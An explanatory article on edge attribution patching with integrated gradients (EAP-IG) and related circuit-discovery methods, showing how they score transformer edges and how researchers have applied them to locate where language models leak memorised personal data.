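# Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients and the search for memorised personal data in attention heads

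## Memorised personal data and the parts of a transformer

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) is a method for estimating how much each internal connection of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, contributes to a chosen behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced the method and tried it on simple language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Language models sometimes reproduce names, addresses and other personal details from their training text, and since 2025 researchers have also used EAP-IG to look for the parts of the network involved. *PATCH* (Hughes, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) applied it in this way to models trained on court records.

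### How a model comes to reproduce personal data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual layout of a letter. But suppose one document gives the address of a Maria Keller as 14 Linden Street. No general rule predicts the 14, so training can reduce the error there only by making 14 more likely after those particular words. If the weights shift far enough in that direction, the model will complete the address when someone types the beginning of the sentence.

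Models write one token at a time, so the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a five-token address has probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the model produces the full address 59% of the time. At 0.1 per token, it does so once in 100,000 attempts.

According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), earlier experiments have linked memorisation to rare or unique sequences, repetition in the training text, larger models and longer prompts. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, tested repetition directly by planting biographies in the training text of their own models, some once and some up to 256 times. How well a model memorised an item depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the whole corpus, so a model memorises a password it sees once better in a small corpus than in a large one. Memory of biographies that appeared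 only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

Personal data, which papers call personally identifiable information or PII, is information that identifies or describes a person. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues distinguish direct identifiers, such as a full name or a phone number, from quasi-identifiers, such as gender or birth date, which identify someone only in combination. They cite estimates that gender, birth date and postal code together uniquely identify between 63% and 87% of the US population.

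A model can output correct personal data without having memorised it. If a prompt gives the name Anna Berg and the model offers anna.berg@gmail.com, it may have followed the usual pattern for email addresses and been right by luck. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much this happens. They scored each prompt by dividing the length of the longest run of characters it shares with the target by the length of the target, so 0 means no hint and 1 means the prompt contains the answer. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, using the 100 tokens before each address in the training text as the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1% of email addresses correctly. The overlap averaged 0.90 in those successes and 0.50 in the failures, and the success rate was close to zero for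 prompts that scored below 0.5. When the prompt offered strong enough hints, the models also completed addresses that were not in the training text.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated memorisation. That seems right for tests that supply a name and ask for an address, but their evidence comes from general-purpose training and leaves out fine-tuning, the shorter second round of training on a specialised collection of documents. Some positive results also do not depend on hints. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, produced 374 distinct addresses from the emails in its training text when prompted 5,000 times with only an empty email header, which contains no name from which to build an address.

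### Measuring leakage

Leakage occurs when personal data from the training text appears in a model's output. It is measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the personal data in the output that was also in the training text, and recall is the share of the personal data in the training text that appears in the output.

Suppose the training documents contain 200 different names. An attacker generates text from the model and finds 50 different names in it, 20 of which are among the 200. Precision is 20/50, or 40%, and recall is 20/200, or 10%. The attacker then generates much more text, which brings the total to 400 different names, 60 of them among the 200. Recall has risen to 30%, but precision has dropped to 15%, so any one name the attacker finds is less likely to be in the training documents.

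The same trade-off shows up in practice. Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They sampled about four million tokens from each model with an empty prompt and used an automatic tagger to find the personal data. They discarded anything that also appeared in a large sample from the public model before fine-tuning, because a model could produce a famous person's name, for example, without having learned it from the court records. GPT-2 small reached a precision of 24.91% and a recall of 9.44%. GPT-2 large reached a recall of 22.96%, but its precision fell from around 50% at half a million tokens to 29.56% for the full sample. Names that occurred twice as often in the records leaked about twice as often.

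Recall therefore depends on the prompts and the sample size as well as the model. An item that never appears in a sample of four million tokens may still appear in response to the right prompt.

### Attention heads, MLP layers and the residual stream

Inside a transformer, each token of the prompt starts as a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The network's layers then run in sequence, each computing a result from the current vectors and adding it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any point, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

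Two types of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, in these steps:

1. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value.
2. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better the match, the more weight a position gets, and the weights add up to 1.
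3. It sums the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

The query and keys determine where an attention head gets information from, and the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and do not use each other's outputs.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the residual stream. Because MLP layers move no information between positions, a model needs attention heads to connect a name at the start of a sentence with an address at the end.

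In circuit research a node is usually one attention head or one MLP layer, and an edge is the path by which one node's output enters a later node's input. Every node has an edge to every node in later layers, because the residual stream is a sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), write the output of layer i as

y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

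where y_0 is the embedding and f_i is the layer's computation. Each term in the brackets is an edge. A researcher can change one term for one receiving node and leave it alone for all the others, which gives a finer test than switching off the whole sending node.

Even a small transformer has many edges. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 nodes. The query, key and value of a head count as separate inputs, which adds more edges.

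- **Into the heads.** Number the layers from 0 to 11. A head in layer l can receive the embedding and the outputs of 13 nodes from each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13l terms. With 12 heads and three inputs per head there are 36 such inputs in each layer, so the total is 36 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 36 × 870 = 31,320.
- **Into the MLP layers.** An MLP layer has one input. It receives the same terms plus the 12 heads of its own layer: 13 + 26 + … + 156 = 1,014.
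- **Into the output.** The final sum contains the embedding and all 156 nodes: 157.

That makes 32,491 edges, the figure Hanna and colleagues give. About 96% of them end in an attention head, largely because there are 12 heads for each MLP layer and each head has three inputs. Even a random selection of edges would therefore consist almost entirely of connections into heads. This matters when a study finds that the edges involved in leakage lead to attention heads.

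### Patching, circuits and faithfulness

To find out which edges matter for a behaviour, researchers compare two prompts that differ in one detail and lead the model to different outputs. The original is the clean prompt and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. In the indirect-object task, a typical clean prompt has Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which should be completed with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so the context no longer makes Mary a likelier answer than John. For personal data, Hughes and colleagues made pairs from court records by swapping one detail for another of the same type, such as Berlin for New York as the place of an arrest, or "Romanian national" for "Turkish national".

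The comparison also needs a metric, which for the indirect-object task is the logit difference. This is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before the scores are converted to probabilities. The difference averages 3.80 for GPT-2 small on the clean prompts, and a difference of that size corresponds to odds of about 45 to 1 in favour of "Mary". On the corrupted prompts it averages 0.03, or nearly even odds.

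Activation patching tests an edge by changing the value it carries. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal values, called activations. They then run it on the clean prompt with the value on one edge replaced by the stored one, and measure how much the metric changes. If the logit difference falls from 3.80 to 2.90, the edge carried something the answer depended on. This method detects only differences between the two prompts. For instance, both versions of the milk sentence call for a name at the end, so the computation that makes a name likely is much the same in both, and patching it changes little even if the answer depends on it.

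Testing 32,491 edges one at a time is slow, and larger models have far more. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing computer code. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each edge without carrying out every patch.

The product of such a search is a circuit, the set of nodes and edges that the researcher selects as responsible for the behaviour. Whether the selection is any good is a separate matter, and the usual test is faithfulness. The researcher runs the model on clean prompts, keeps the edges inside the circuit as they are and patches all the others with corrupted values at once. If the circuit really does the work, the behaviour should survive. Hanna and colleagues put the result on a common scale:

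faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the metric with only the circuit intact, and b and b′ are the metrics for the whole model on clean and corrupted prompts, respectively. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the whole model on corrupted prompts, and 1 means it matches the whole model on clean prompts. For the indirect-object task, b is 3.80 and b′ is 0.03, so a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03), or about 0.79.

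A faithfulness score applies only to the metric and prompt pairs used to compute it. A circuit could be perfectly faithful on prompts where the model prefers the right nationality because the rest of the sentence reveals it. High faithfulness would then be good evidence of how the model makes that choice, but no evidence that it had memorised anything.

### What it means to locate personal data

Researchers who report locating memorised data in a model may be making any of three claims. A storage claim is that particular weights hold the data, such as Maria Keller's address. A retrieval claim is that, given her name, the model's computation brings the address to the output along a particular path. An influence claim is more modest. It is that interfering with a particular part of the model changes whether the address comes out.

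An attention head can affect whether a model outputs a memorised address without storing the address itself. For example, a head might carry the information that an address is due at this point in a letter. Disabling it would suppress memorised and invented addresses alike. Another head might move "Maria Keller" to the end of the sentence, where an MLP layer turns the name into "14 Linden Street". That head is on the retrieval path, but the address is stored in the weights of the MLP layer.

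There is also good evidence that a model can store an item without producing it. Wei and colleagues recovered details of their planted biographies almost every time when the biography had appeared 16 times in training and the prompt supplied most of the other facts. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the same model was much less accurate. They treat their tests as a lower bound on what the model has memorised. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) likewise notes that verbatim memorisation of a text does not necessarily predict whether plain questions will elicit the information.

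*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding three models for correct answers to factual questions containing no personal data made it easier to extract email addresses they had memorised long before. The models never produced any addresses from a control group they had not seen, so they were not just guessing more. The extra training could not have supplied the extracted addresses, so the weights must already have held them in some form.

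Activation patching most directly tests influence, because it changes an internal value and measures the effect on the output. A faithful circuit also supports a claim about retrieval, at least for the prompts tested. Neither identifies the weights that store an item, because the experiments change only the values passed between nodes, not the weights. Hughes and colleagues found that leakage dropped after they disabled certain edges, and concluded that it "localizes to identifiable circuit edges". That conclusion follows from the experiment if it is about influence, but a claim about where the model stores the names would need a different kind of evidence.

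## How EAP-IG scores an edge

Each activation-patching test takes a full run of the model, known as a forward pass. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs therefore takes more than 32 million forward passes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count twice as many because they include a clean run for every patched one. They computed exact scores for only one task.

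### ACDC: testing edges in sequence

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the next node, beginning with the output, and pick one of the edges into it.
2. Run the model on the clean prompts, with corrupted values on that edge and on every edge removed so far.
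3. Measure how far the predictions are from those of the full model. If the gap has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

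ACDC tests each edge in a network that already lacks the edges it removed earlier, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Many small increases in the gap can also add up. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses ACDC but avoids this accumulation by comparing the total gap with τ. Both versions have to run the model at least once for every edge.

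### EAP: estimating the effect from a gradient

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all these runs with an estimate. Nanda introduced the underlying idea in *Attribution Patching*, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) built a circuit search on it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

The method needs a loss L that is low when the model behaves as expected. Hanna and colleagues use the negative of the task performance metric. For a prompt about a Romanian national, the loss could be the model's score for "Turkish" minus its score for "Romanian".

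Take an edge from node u to node v. Node u outputs the vector z_u on the clean prompt and z′_u on the corrupted one, and patching the edge replaces the first with the second. For a small enough change, the effect on the loss is the size of the change times the slope. With vectors, the slope is a gradient, which has one number for each entry of the vector and gives the rate at which the loss changes as that entry increases. The estimate is therefore

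L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L(s),

where s is the clean prompt and ∇_v L(s) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose u outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (−0.3, 0.5). The score is (−2) × (−0.3) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second entry has the steeper gradient but contributes nothing, because it is the same on both prompts.

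As Hughes and colleagues describe the scores, a head belongs to the leakage circuit if its activations are sensitive to a change in the personal detail and it is important for predicting that detail correctly. These two conditions roughly correspond to the two factors in the formula. However, a high score does not guarantee that both factors are high, because the product can also be large when one is very large and the other is modest.

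The formula uses the gradient at the input of v because that input is a sum. Adding a small amount to any one term changes the sum by the same amount, so all the edges into v share one gradient. All the edges out of u share one difference, z′_u − z_u. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding and 156 nodes) and 445 receiving inputs, so 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

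For each prompt pair, EAP runs a forward pass on the corrupted prompt, a forward pass on the clean prompt, and a backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per pair.

The estimate can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared it with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large. In the worst cases they examined, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly as the value on the edge moved towards the corrupted one, so the initial slope overstated the total change. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the approximation worked well for the outputs of attention heads but badly for the first MLP layer, whose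 output is a large part of the residual stream at that point.

### Where the gradient is flat

EAP can also miss an important edge altogether. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that when only one key changes, the attention weight on that position is a sigmoid of how well the key matches the query. The sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

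Suppose that the loss is −σ(a), where σ(a) is the share of its attention that a head gives to one position, and that the activation a is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching reduces that share from 98% to 50%, so the loss rises from −0.98 to −0.50 and the true effect is 0.48. EAP uses the slope at a = 4, where the loss curve is almost flat. The slope there is −0.018, so EAP's estimate is (0 − 4) × (−0.018) = 0.07, about a seventh of the true effect.

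Kramár and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They scored nodes rather than edges, and many of the important nodes that the gradient estimate missed were queries and keys that caused large shifts in attention when patched. The estimate could make the same error for a head that puts nearly all its attention on a defendant's name. To address this, the researchers recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less compute than two extra forward passes.

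They also describe how the estimate can miss a node that affects the output directly and through later layers, in opposite directions. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far smaller than the real total effect.

### EAP-IG: averaging over blended inputs

EAP-IG addresses the flat-gradient problem by measuring the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. It borrows this from integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has essentially the same formula as an older input-attribution method with the same weakness, so they applied the same cure. The score of the edge from u to v becomes

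(z′_u − z_u) · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m) / m, where g_k = ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)).

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the input embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps. With m = 5, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, and subtract the clean outputs from the corrupted ones.
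3. Blend the two sets of input embeddings in five proportions: 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
4. Run the model forward on each blend, compute the loss, and run it backward to get the gradient at every node's input.
5. Average the five gradients at each input.
6. For each edge, multiply the sender's difference by the receiver's average gradient, entry by entry, and add up the products over all entries and all token positions.
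7. Average the result over all prompt pairs.

Embeddings are lists of numbers, so the method can mix them, for example as 40% "Romanian" and 60% "Turkish". Tokens that are the same in both prompts keep their embeddings throughout. The prompts need the same number of tokens because the method subtracts one from the other position by position. One pair from the court records replaces Berlin with New York, which turns one token into two for GPT-2, so that pair needs padding or some other alignment first.

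In the sigmoid example, we assume the activation changes linearly with the blend, from 0 for the corrupted input to 4 for the clean one.

| Clean share of the blend | Activation | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | −0.250 |
| 20% | 0.8 | −0.214 |
| 40% | 1.6 | −0.140 |
| 60% | 2.4 | −0.076 |
| 80% | 3.2 | −0.038 |
| 100% | 4.0 | −0.018 |

EAP uses only the last row, while EAP-IG averages the last five, which gives −0.097 and a score of (0 − 4) × (−0.097) = 0.39. This is much closer to the true 0.48. It is still too low because the sum includes the clean end of the path, where the slope is flattest, but not the corrupted end, where it is steepest. With 50 steps the score would be 0.47.

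In a real network, blending the inputs changes every activation at once, whereas patching an edge changes only the value on that edge. EAP-IG therefore computes each gradient with the other activations shifted too, so adding more steps does not make the score converge on the true effect of the patch.

### The number of steps and the cost

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps were too few for the Greater-Than task, but with three or more, the resulting circuits performed about equally well. They chose five to leave a margin. Hughes and colleagues used the recommended default settings for the court records.

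Five steps is fewer than the 20 to 300 usually recommended for integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why five may be enough. The clean and corrupted prompts are probably much closer together than the pairs used in image recognition, which are usually a photograph and a black image. The scores may also not need to be very accurate. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores correlated better with real patching effects than EAP scores did, but their average error was hardly smaller. The scores are therefore more useful for picking out important edges than for measuring how important each one is.

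The extra computation is modest. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, EAP-IG takes the equivalent of 16 or 17 forward passes per prompt pair, depending on whether the program reuses the clean run as the last blend. That is about four times as much as EAP. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured nearly the same ratio on the indirect-object task, where EAP took 12.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 49.7.

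Implementations differ in which points they average over, so two studies that report the same number of steps may have used different points. In Hanna and colleagues' formula, EAP-IG with one step (m = 1) uses only the gradient at the clean input, which makes it the same as EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that this is not true of the version in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of tests for these methods.

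### KL divergence as a loss

The logit difference requires a right answer and a wrong one to compare. KL divergence suits any task because it compares the patched model's whole output distribution with its normal one, which is partly why Conmy and colleagues recommend it for patching.

EAP cannot use the divergence as its metric because the method takes its gradient at the clean input. There the output is the normal output, so the divergence is 0, its lowest possible value. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so every edge would score 0. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients at blended inputs, where the output differs from the normal one and the slope is generally not zero. With five steps, only the last, at the clean input, contributes nothing to the score.

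KL divergence registers any change in the output, which is a drawback when studying personal data. An edge that moves probability from "Romanian" to "Turkish" can score highly, but so can one that moves it from "Romanian" to "foreign". The logit difference between the two nationalities is a narrower measure.

### Other ways to average the gradient

Some versions of EAP-IG blend activations instead of inputs. Méloux and colleagues list the two as separate methods, EAP-IG (inputs) and EAP-IG (activations), but the distinction is easy to miss. For instance, Zhang and colleagues' formula for EAP-IG uses activations where Hanna and colleagues' formula uses input embeddings.

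Blending a node's output directly is closer to what patching does, because the earlier parts of the network stay as they are. But it is slower, because nodes in different layers affect each other, so the program has to handle one group of parallel nodes at a time and repeat all the steps for each group. GPT-2 small has about 25 such groups (the embedding, 12 sets of attention heads and 12 MLP layers), which makes about 125 blended runs instead of five. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower version performed about as well as theirs. A shortcut that blends all the activations at once did worse on five of their six tasks.

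Averaging just two gradients, one at the clean input and one at the corrupted input, takes less computation. In the sigmoid example, this average is −0.134 and the score is 0.54, which is slightly too high. EAP-IG with two steps instead uses the clean input and the halfway point, and gives a score of only 0.25. Hanna and colleagues included the clean-corrupted average as a baseline and found it quite strong, which did not especially surprise them, since EAP-IG itself needs so few steps. EAP-IG beat it on only one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Most of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP may therefore come from measuring gradients beyond the clean prompt, rather than from blending the clean and corrupted inputs.

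Zhang and colleagues instead changed the path. For an edge they examined in the indirect-object task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight line between the two activations. Their method, EAP-GP, starts from the clean activation and uses the model's gradient at each step to move in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to what it would be with the corrupted value. It then averages the gradients at the points along this path and multiplies the average by the usual difference.

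The EAP-GP paper reports more faithful circuits, but its explanation is not entirely convincing. In the sigmoid example, averaging the gradient over the whole line, including the flat part, gives exactly the right answer, so a flat stretch is not an error in itself. On a curved path, however, multiplying the average gradient by the straight-line difference no longer estimates the total change in the loss. EAP-GP may rank edges better, but its scores are harder to interpret as patching effects. It is also slower, taking 232.5 seconds on the task that took EAP-IG 49.7 seconds.

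*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests another substitute, RelP, which keeps the multiplication but treats some intermediate values as constants in the backward pass.

### Scores for each token position

EAP and EAP-IG give each edge one score for the whole prompt. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes the usual procedure of adding up the products over all positions and then averaging over the prompts. This treats an edge as relevant at every position or at none, although a head that carries a name to the end of a sentence may do nothing useful at other positions.

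Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identify two errors caused by summing an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 5 at the name and −5 at the last token gets a total of 0 and is missed. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions gets 10, so it ranks above one that scores 8 at the single position that matters. They measured both effects for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Preventing scores at different positions from cancelling changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using a different part of the data with the same method changed only 3.9%.

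An alternative, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges between positions, which the standard method lacks. For example, an attention head at position 9 can draw on position 4 through the key and value at position 4, and through its own query at position 9. To score one of these connections, PEAP recomputes the head's output with only that key, value or query corrupted, then multiplies the change in the output by the gradient at that output. This step recomputes the attention weights exactly, so it avoids the flat part of the attention curve.

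Scores can be averaged by token position only if each position plays the same role in every prompt, which is rare in natural text. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and add up the scores within each span. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another then count as the same position. A language model can generate and apply the labels. Court records would need a similar method because names vary in length and position.

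Scores can also cancel between prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, so an edge that helps on some prompts and hurts on others still gets a high score. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which uses PEAP to study how language models grade text, adds a correction for pairs whose effects run in opposite directions.

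### From edges to heads

Researchers looking for memorised personal data often want to know which attention heads are involved. The simplest rule is to include a head if any selected edge begins or ends at it, but this does not rank the heads.

To rank heads, a researcher can score each one directly by multiplying the difference in its output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) calls this node attribution patching (NAP), or NAP-IG when the gradient is averaged over blends. A head affects the loss only through its outgoing edges, so the gradient at its output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. With the same blends, its NAP-IG score is therefore the sum of the EAP-IG scores of its outgoing edges. Nanda lists this additivity as one convenience of a linear estimate, since real patching effects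 do not generally add up this way.

Positive and negative edge scores can cancel when they are summed. A head with one outgoing edge at 0.5 and another at −0.4 scores 0.1 and ranks below a head with a single edge at 0.2. Summing absolute scores avoids this, but the total then depends on how many edges a head has. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges and three incoming ones, while a head in the last layer has two outgoing and 432 incoming. A ranking based on the number of strong edges, or on their total absolute score, can therefore favour early or late heads because of their position alone.

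The sign of a score shows the direction of the estimated effect. When the loss is minus the metric, a positive score means that corrupting the edge should make the model do worse, so the edge supports the right answer, while a negative score means that corrupting it should make the model do better. In the indirect-object task, for example, some heads, called negative name movers, make the correct name less likely. If an edge with a negative score works against a memorised nationality, disabling it should make the model more likely to output that nationality.

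Studies use different sign conventions. Syed and colleagues estimate the change in the metric rather than the loss, so the edges that support the right name mostly have negative scores in their results. According to the *edge attribution patching* documentation page for auto_circuit, a circuit-finding library, their paper and code subtract the activations in opposite orders. The sign makes no difference to a method that uses only the size of the score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB* that whether to count negative effects depends on the aim. Someone looking for the components that promote a behaviour can leave them out, but a full account of how the model arrives at its output has to include them. With KL divergence as the loss, the sign no longer shows whether an edge supports the right answer, because any departure from the normal output increases the divergence, whether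 it makes that answer more or less likely.

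## How a threshold turns scores into a circuit

EAP-IG scores every edge in the model, but a researcher still has to choose which edges to keep in the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, treat this selection as a separate stage and note that it has received much less attention than the scoring.

### The n highest scores

The simplest rule is to sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top n, as Syed and colleagues did. The drawback is that the selected edges may not connect to each other. Take a tiny network with one attention head, A, in its first layer and two heads, B and C, in its second. Suppose six of its edges have these scores and the rest score 0:

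| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A → B | 1.2 |
| C → output | −0.6 |
| embedding → C | 0.5 |
| A → output | 0.4 |
| embedding → A | 0.3 |
| B → output | 0.2 |

With n = 4, the rule keeps the first four edges. But B has no selected edge leading onwards, so what it receives from A never reaches the output. A has no selected edge coming in, so in a faithfulness test it receives only corrupted values and behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune the circuit by removing every node that has no parent (a node that feeds it) or no child (a node it feeds), along with its edges, and repeating until no such nodes remain. In this example, pruning removes A and B, along with the highest-scoring edge, and leaves only embedding → C and C → output.

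When Hanna and colleagues used plain EAP scores to find circuits for subject-verb agreement, pruning removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. One reason was that EAP underrated the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer and selected many heads with no parents. Pruning reduced a 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges with EAP and 916 with EAP-IG.

### The greedy search

To avoid losing so many edges, Hanna and colleagues grow the circuit backwards from the output:

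1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List all the edges that are not yet in the circuit but end at a node that is.
3. Add the one with the highest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has n edges, then prune.

In the example, the search adds C → output, embedding → C, A → output and embedding → A, in that order. Pruning keeps all four edges. Every node in a greedy circuit has a route to the output, but it may lack a parent. If the search had stopped after three edges, A would have had no parent and pruning would have removed it.

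The search also looks only one edge ahead. It misses A → B, which scores 1.2, because it can reach B only through B → output, which scores 0.2. The connected four-edge circuit with the highest total absolute score consists of embedding → A, A → B, B → output and A → output. Its total is 2.1, compared with 1.8 for the greedy circuit.

Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best circuit exactly is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast on large networks. Nikankin and colleagues tried to find it in models of up to two billion parameters using integer linear programming, a standard technique for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Their circuits had much higher total scores than greedy ones but were only slightly more faithful. They suggest that the scores themselves are the weak point, which makes sense because EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching only roughly.

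The greedy search seems worth the extra work compared with the top-n rule. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, built circuits for the indirect-object task with both methods from the same EAP-IG scores, and the greedy circuits were more faithful overall.

### Signed and absolute scores

Both rules use absolute scores, so they keep edges that work against the right answer as well as edges that support it. With signed scores, where a positive score means the edge supports the right answer, the greedy search in the example never reaches C and finds the four edges of the best circuit.

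A circuit selected this way can outperform the model it came from, because it leaves out the parts that reduce the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The area would be 1 if circuits matched the model at every size, but it was 2.49 for greedy circuits built from signed scores for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Hanna and colleagues want a full account of the model's behaviour, so they rank by absolute score instead.

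Ranking edges by absolute score can make small circuits perform badly, because a few negative edges can dominate them. In Elimadi's tests, indirect-object circuits of 64 edges or fewer all had negative faithfulness, meaning they did worse than the whole model does when given corrupted prompts. He thinks the absolute ranking is the likely cause.

Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise that fills a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute score. They measured the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, where smaller is better. The compromise reduced this area from 0.041 to 0.022 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, but it helped in only three of their six combinations of model and task. The sign of a score can also change between samples of the same data, as it did for about 9% of GPT-2 small's edges.

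### The rule for personal data

A percentile cut is the top-n rule with n set as a share of the edges. Hughes and colleagues use one to select edges for names, locations and race (which includes nationality):

1. Score the edges separately for each type of personal data, using 1,000 prompt pairs per type.
2. For each type, find the 95th or 99th percentile of the scores and keep the edges at or above it.
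3. Keep only the edges that are in all three sets.

The last step rests on the assumption that different types of personal data leak through common pathways. This step leaves out any edge that matters only for names, however high its score. It may also favour edges that matter for almost any prediction. For instance, the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer is important in many of the simple tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied, and the rule would not exclude it.

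The published algorithm compares signed scores with the threshold. If the scores are spread symmetrically around zero, a signed 95% cut keeps the positive half of the strongest 10% of edges and drops the negative half. This suits Hughes and colleagues, who go on to disable the selected edges, because disabling an edge that suppresses a memorised name could increase leakage. But the cut works only if positive scores mean support for the right answer. Some implementations use the opposite convention, and the same cut would then select the edges that suppress leakage.

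When a researcher disables a few selected edges and leaves the rest of the model intact, those edges also do not need to form a connected circuit, because each can affect the output through unselected edges. Pruning matters in a faithfulness test because everything outside the circuit carries corrupted values.

Hughes and colleagues take their percentiles from *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how circuits change when a model learns arithmetic. Wang and colleagues first kept 5% of the edges, which was enough for a faithfulness above 70%. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for 1–2%, but on easier tasks and a smaller model. Wang and colleagues then used the 95th percentile of the scores to thin out the circuits and compare their main connections before and after fine-tuning. Their scores were absolute values,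 and they don't describe a 99% cut. Nothing in the paper suggests that either percentile separates the edges involved in memorisation from the rest.

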